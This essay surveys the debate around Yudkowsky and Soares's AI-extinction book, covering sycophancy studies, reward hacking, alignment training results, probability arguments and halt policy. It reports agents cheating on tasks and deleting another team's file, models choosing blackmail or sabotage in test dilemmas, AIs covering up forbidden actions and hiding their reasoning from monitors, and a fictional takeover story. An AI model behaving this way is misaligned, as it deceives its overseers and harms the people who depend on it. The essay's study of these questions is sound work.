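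Both sides have a point. The list is evidence against the idea that making AIs nice is easy, but it does little to show whether their drives are alien. Whether they are alien may not matter much for safety. Someone replying to the essay called alien preferences a "red herring", arguing that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too.

Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour much less weight. They argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that explanation isn't plausible without specific evidence.

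Some invented numbers show when it makes sense to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. Suppose that an AI with good values behaves well in 99% of tests, and one with bad values behaves well in 95%, because it was trained to behave well. A single bad result then multiplies the odds that the AI has bad values by five (5% divided by 1%), while a single good result lowers them by only about 4%. Bad behaviour therefore deserves far more attention, but the good results add up. If the tests are independent, 39 good results roughly cancel one bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore good behaviour altogether only if an AI with bad values would pass the tests just as often as one with good values. A capable AI that was hiding its aims might do that, and then passing any number of tests would not be evidence of good values.

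### Why chatbots flatter people

Collier's other example of a fault that isn't mysterious is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. She says it happens because flattery keeps people engaged, which makes models more profitable. A MIRI employee who had spent a few months researching sycophancy objected in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Most alignment researchers blame human feedback, since developers train models to earn high ratings from people, and people may like agreement. The employee thought even this explanation was far from certain, and that nobody knows what happens inside a model when it flatters someone.

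The comment relies on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers.

To find the cause, Sharma and colleagues first examined 15,000 pairs of responses from which people had picked the better one. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of their choice, but they also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

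They then examined the preference model used to train Claude 2, which scores responses by how much people would like them and, for harmlessness, by AI judgments. An assistant wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt, and they kept the one the preference model scored highest. Having more responses to choose from increases the scoring's effect on the result, so if the scoring causes sycophancy, sycophancy should rise with the number of responses. It rose on only one of three measures, how far users' stated likes and dislikes swayed the assistant's feedback on arguments. On the other two, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

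Two of the measures of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the stage in which the preference model rewards good responses. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed. In another test, which used 266 common misconceptions, the preference model chose a persuasive sycophantic response over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

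The MIRI employee is right that this is mixed evidence, and Sharma and colleagues conclude only that human preferences are part of the cause. But the employee and Collier are partly answering different questions. A company can have an obvious commercial reason to tolerate flattery even if nobody knows how the network produces it, and that uncertainty doesn't make the motive alien either.

Newer work at Meta points to several fairly modest causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only when the user needs correcting. In three collections of human judgments, people preferred the more agreeable response by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but often when the user was right.

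The second cause is the instructions that developers give to AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions for 20 pleasant-sounding values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained under instructions like these wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values.

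Personal information had the largest effect. A short user profile placed just before the question raised wrongful agreement by an average of about seven points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so at least one developer has almost eliminated the fault on this test.

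### Old arguments and alchemists

Collier finds the least sign of anything learned since 2008 in chapter five, which argues that a superintelligence would kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares answer five objections there: that an AI might find people useful, trade with them, have a use for some modified kind of human, keep them as pets, or simply not care enough to kill them. She thinks some of the answers are good, but people were already giving all of them in 2008. She calls the book a "regression" because it doesn't explain why MIRI's view still holds now that we know so much more about AI. An old argument can still be correct, and Harms's point about architecture applies here too, but if modern AI makes no difference to these answers, it can't confirm them.

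A smaller dispute, about alchemists, touches the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write that optimistic AI researchers sound like alchemists proclaiming grand principles for turning lead into gold. Collier objects that real alchemical texts are painfully specific, and that Isaac Newton's alchemy reads much like his physics. Harms thinks the comparison is about people who knew particular processes but not the general principles, and grew overconfident. Collier replied that alchemists were interested in both, were often natural scientists themselves, and don't seem to have been more arrogant than other scholars. She added that alchemists sound nothing like Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

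Collier makes the better case about the history, but the comparison with AI doesn't really depend on it. Developers have recipes that work but no theory of why they work, so it is hard to know when a recipe will stop working.

### Whether fixes carry over

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier described Sydney and MechaHitler as problems developers had solved technically. She thought that if companies made it a priority, they could also solve reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A commenter replied that companies had known about serious cheating in models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release but hadn't been able to fix it in time. The commenter added that companies often patch a fault without knowing its cause, so the patch may not cover similar faults.

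Developers have since made progress on cheating, though very unevenly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

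A spread this wide suggests that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of current methods. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't simply train on them. But even 0.8% is 80 cheating runs in every 10,000, and we can't infer from a low rate on ordinary tasks how a much more capable agent would behave with more to gain. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

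Anthropic has directly tested whether fixes carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data brought it down to about 1%.

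Training this close to the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, so it made the fault harder to detect without making the model much safer overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results with conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Although these looked much less like the test, they worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about a 28th of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers think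 Sonnet 4 had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes. If they're right, the bad behaviour came from human writing, and training on better writing helped reduce it.

Some fixes also carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and a model 4.7 times larger is still far from a superintelligence.

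Serious misbehaviour hasn't gone away, however. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards more urgent problems, such as working out why a model misbehaved.

Lindsey's team also worries that it is getting harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team wants to inspect the activity inside the networks, which might help distinguish an AI with good values from one that merely passes the tests.

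## Certain doom or unacceptable risk, and what each implies for policy

In her comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Yudkowsky and Soares set themselves the harder task of showing that no current plan can work and that everyone will definitely die. She doesn't think they succeed, and says the book would have frustrated her even if she had agreed with all its conclusions.

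Collier contrasts the book with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity fails for plausible human reasons and other people in the same position might have succeeded. She reads Yudkowsky and Soares as leaving no room for anyone to succeed. She thinks their confidence comes from a very specific set of beliefs about the future, so they should be less confident if any one of those beliefs is wrong.

### How sure the argument can make anyone

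To illustrate her point with invented numbers, suppose the case for extinction needs five independent premises, each 90% likely. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, someone would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise.

But the premises probably aren't independent. For instance, if alignment is harder than researchers think, several of them become more likely. If all five were always true or false together, their combined probability would be 90%. It can't be lower than 50%, however the premises are related. The 59% figure is only the chance that this argument is right, and extinction could happen in other ways. If extinction still had a 30% chance when the argument failed, the total risk would be about 71%.

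The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used similar reasoning against the story of Sable. The AI builds biological weapons, blackmails everyone in its way and somehow escapes the authorities' notice, and Marcus thinks so many improbable steps make the story very unlikely. Mowshowitz (2025) replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable tries several plans at once and expects some to fail, so one failed step doesn't make people safe. That is a good defence of the story, but it doesn't answer Collier's objection, because backup plans only make a takeover more likely if the AI already wants one.

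Harms has also criticised this kind of multiplication, which the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used to estimate the risk from a series of conditional probabilities. Harms praised the blogger's good faith but argued that the method hides other paths to catastrophe and failures that tend to occur together.

Even so, Harms agreed with Collier that the book doesn't show that building superintelligence means certain death. Harms would be surprised if anyone became as confident as Yudkowsky just by reading it, and had hoped only that it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and worth acting on. Harms also rejected the easy defence that the book predicts death only if we use today's alignment techniques, because the outcome depends on how good the techniques will be when someone builds superintelligence, which is hard to know in advance.

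Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky and Soares never promised a watertight proof and claimed only that the outcome is obvious unless we learn something surprising. Collier answered that her complaint was more about the claim that doom is *inevitable*. If it is, the only option is to make sure nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is merely possible, people have to weigh risks and consider how future AIs might change the situation.

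Another reply was that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is only about building superintelligence soon. This correction is fair, since they write about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", and Harms says they think a wiser and better-prepared civilisation could and should build a safe one. But the claim still includes a forecast that alignment research won't catch up in time. Even a commenter who leaned towards Yudkowsky and Soares's side called it only "a medium call" that research on AI's abilities will advance faster than research on alignment.

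### Why the details change the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs at the time of Collier's review used tens of thousands of chips. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI techniques. If a country insisted on building a data centre outside the treaty, they think the other powers should be ready to destroy it by sabotage or air strikes, even if that country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

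Collier calls the chip proposal "draconian" and traces it to the beliefs that the danger will come from a single superintelligence, that other systems won't be able to monitor or counter it, and that it will improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. She thinks these details matter because someone who rejects them might prefer to use AIs to watch other AIs, or to regulate only the largest training runs.

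Harms denies that the argument needs a single AI, and also objects that people can monitor and counter an AI until it becomes smart enough to escape them. Harms has never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously suggest that computing power will be irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares justify such a low limit on chips more simply, saying that nobody knows how to calculate the fatal number, so it's safest to stay far below it.

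That reason holds whether there will be one superintelligence or a thousand. But it holds only if a fairly small cluster of chips could be dangerous, which is much more plausible if better software can make up for a lack of hardware. So Collier is right that the limit depends on a view of how AI will develop, though not on all the beliefs she lists.

### What a halt would cost

According to Collier, mainstream AI safety organisations think policies like these are impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy" if anyone did. Harms asked how they would do that much damage. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000, so eight cost more than $200,000. It also needed the power and cooling of a data centre, so few people would have dozens at home. People could keep using the existing ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky and Soares favour exceptions for medical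 AI. Harms accepts that Nvidia's share price would fall, but says that missing out on future gains is different from becoming poorer.

These figures show that monitoring chips would affect few people directly. Halting AI development would be much more expensive, because investors have already paid for the models they expect to come next. One commenter estimated that AI accounted for more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and AI investment for perhaps 20% of US economic growth. The commenter guessed that the proposal would cause a large market crash and possibly a small recession, but wasn't sure that this counts as tanking the global economy.

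Another commenter tentatively thought it doesn't, because governments often pass policies that reduce growth by a fifth. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year would still grow by 1.6%. A third thought the larger loss would come later, since a halt would remove a major source of future growth and leave much of humanity poor for longer, but that a halt was still plausibly worth it. Someone else was happy to call any policy that takes more than 10% off the S&P 500 "tanking", but pointed out that other serious safety plans might do the same. One such plan, as the commenter understood it, was Redwood Research's proposal to let AI speed up AI research thirtyfold and then stop until alignment is solved.

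These rough guesses about the United States make a crash and a recession plausible, but they don't support the stronger claim about the global economy. Another commenter argued that monitoring AI chips should be no harder than tracking guns or prescription drugs, and perhaps easier, because so few factories make the chips.

### A one-in-ten chance of ruin

MacAskill similarly disagreed with MIRI. He wrote that the proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, and that a badly designed one could do harm by letting slower developers catch up with the leaders. He also thought the proposal distracted from more practical measures.

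Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied by questioning the premises behind MacAskill's optimism. As Bensinger understood it, that optimism requires alignment to be fairly easy, researchers to have enough time, AI not to accelerate its own development too much, and even the least careful companies to behave responsibly. Bensinger found it hard to be more than 90% confident that all of this holds, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Nobody would let their family board a plane with those odds unless it were the only plane out of a war zone, and even then they would be desperate to find a better option.

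MacAskill said Bensinger had misunderstood him, and Bensinger apologised in case he had. MacAskill puts the risk at roughly 1% to 10% and thinks the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable. He wants to try everything that might help, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't arguing that the chance of ruin is 10%. Someone could believe both that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he doesn't know anyone who does.

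The choice between modest measures and campaigning for a global halt depends on how large the risk is and how much modest measures would reduce it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 10%, modest measures would halve it, and a halt would cut it to 1% but has only a 5% chance of happening. The modest measures reduce the risk by five percentage points, while campaigning for a halt reduces it by less than half a point on average. Now suppose the risk is 95%, modest measures would reduce it by one point, and a halt would cut it to 10% but still has only a 5% chance of happening. Campaigning for a halt then reduces the risk by more than four points on average.

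So a one-in-ten chance of ruin is a strong reason to halt if a halt is possible and would work, but a weaker reason to campaign for one instead of more modest measures. Mowshowitz made much the same point about a reviewer who wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to compromise. Yudkowsky and Soares believe politically acceptable measures would barely help, so they have little to gain by asking only for those. Mowshowitz has more hope for smaller measures, and thinks people who share that hope should pursue them while also supporting the larger request.

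MacAskill worries that the two campaigns interfere with each other. He once tried to persuade a potential donor, who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, to start funding it. The donor took AI safety to mean stopping AI development, thought this would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. Bensinger doubts that campaigning for monitoring and regulation does much harm to other safety work. One donor's reaction can't settle the disagreement, but it shows how a demand for a complete halt can affect people who already take the risk seriously.

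### Whether to recommend a flawed book

Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended the book despite their doubts. Alexander worried that the takeover story sounded like science fiction. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" in the title. Mowshowitz also isn't convinced that a worldwide ban is the only way to survive, but wants governments to prepare for one. Mowshowitz thinks an eye-catching claim starts a discussion in which people can explain which weaker claim they accept.

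The writer Aella was less patient with reviewers, comparing them to scientists who hear a colleague warn the public about an asteroid and complain that it is moving 20% slower than claimed. She wanted more reviewers to begin by saying that they were very worried too. Collier mentions her own worry only in a parenthesis, and she admits that in her "heart of hearts" she cares more about whether the book's arguments are solid than about whether it raises awareness.

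Kelsey Piper shared this priority. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she wrote that when a book's central claim is that we are all going to die, "the only question that matters" is whether it's correct. Raymond Arnold's *The title is reasonable* (2025) defends the book's title against several complaints, including one very like Collier's, that the critic might have agreed with a similar title. Arnold answered the charge of exaggeration by pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares literally believe the title. This shows that they are honest, which Collier had never denied.

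Vaniver was more interested in what outsiders would think. Virologists may reasonably debate among themselves whether to make diseases deadlier in order to study them, but the rest of society might ask whether they are insane. Vaniver also defended Yudkowsky and Soares for answering the safety ideas of famous people such as Elon Musk, not just the most careful plans, since Musk directs far more money than the researchers behind those plans. This is a good reason to write a book for the general public. Readers may not need to know whether the risk is 20% or 95% before objecting to it, but they need to know something about the difference when they choose what to ask of governments.

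Mowshowitz called Collier's review the most disappointing, given Asterisk's usual standards, but did not agree with Bensinger that it was among the worst. He said reading it felt "like arguing with a phantom", because the book's argument requires neither FOOM nor a single AI, as Harms had also said. Mowshowitz thinks even what people call slow progress is fast enough to leave us effectively one attempt, after many warnings that we are ignoring.

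Jeffrey Ladish, another critic, didn't think Collier had described Yudkowsky and Soares's views in a way they would recognise. But he agreed that Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect AI to advance quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, and he thought AIs between those levels might help with alignment research. Mowshowitz called the extra time "a major source of hope". Both critics accept one of Collier's main pieces of evidence and the hopeful conclusion she draws from it.

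People who are less worried about AI also found the review useful. The economist Tyler Cowen included it and MacAskill's review in a collection of links, which Mowshowitz read as a way of dismissing the book. Collier can't control how others use her review, but this kind of use is what worried Aella and Harms when they asked for more solidarity.

The argument resumed on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, when MIRI was trying to raise $6 million. MIRI's staff reported that members of Congress had described the book as a valuable influence on their thinking, which is some evidence that it worked as a warning. In the comments, a critic quoted Collier's review and asked why Yudkowsky had never explained his move from symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules, to deep learning. The critic later warned that some recollections in the comment were unreliable.

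Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied, much as Harms had, that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. He said we can predict that a strong chess program will win even though we can't predict its moves. Another commenter accused Sabien of defending an easier claim than the one in the book. The commenter found it reasonable to say that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, but didn't think it followed that it will almost certainly kill everybody. An AI might, for example, win and then make a deal with people.

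Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims, and found it very strange that critics demand an airtight case that AI is dangerous rather than an airtight case for building it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it's fine to build superintelligence until someone proves that it will kill us. But Collier doesn't think that, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves chose to argue for near certainty.

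### Calls to slow down in 2026

Since then, people inside the AI companies have begun asking for slower development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

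Amodei opposes a general pause, so this is far from the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. It's closer to MacAskill's approach, and it would give people some of the time between generations of AI that Collier's argument relies on. But a 90-day wait is only two thirds of the time it took AIs' time horizons to double at the 2025 rate of progress, which was about 135 days. The power to block training could matter more, because it would give the US government part of the minimum that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, which is the means to stop later if the evidence gets worse.
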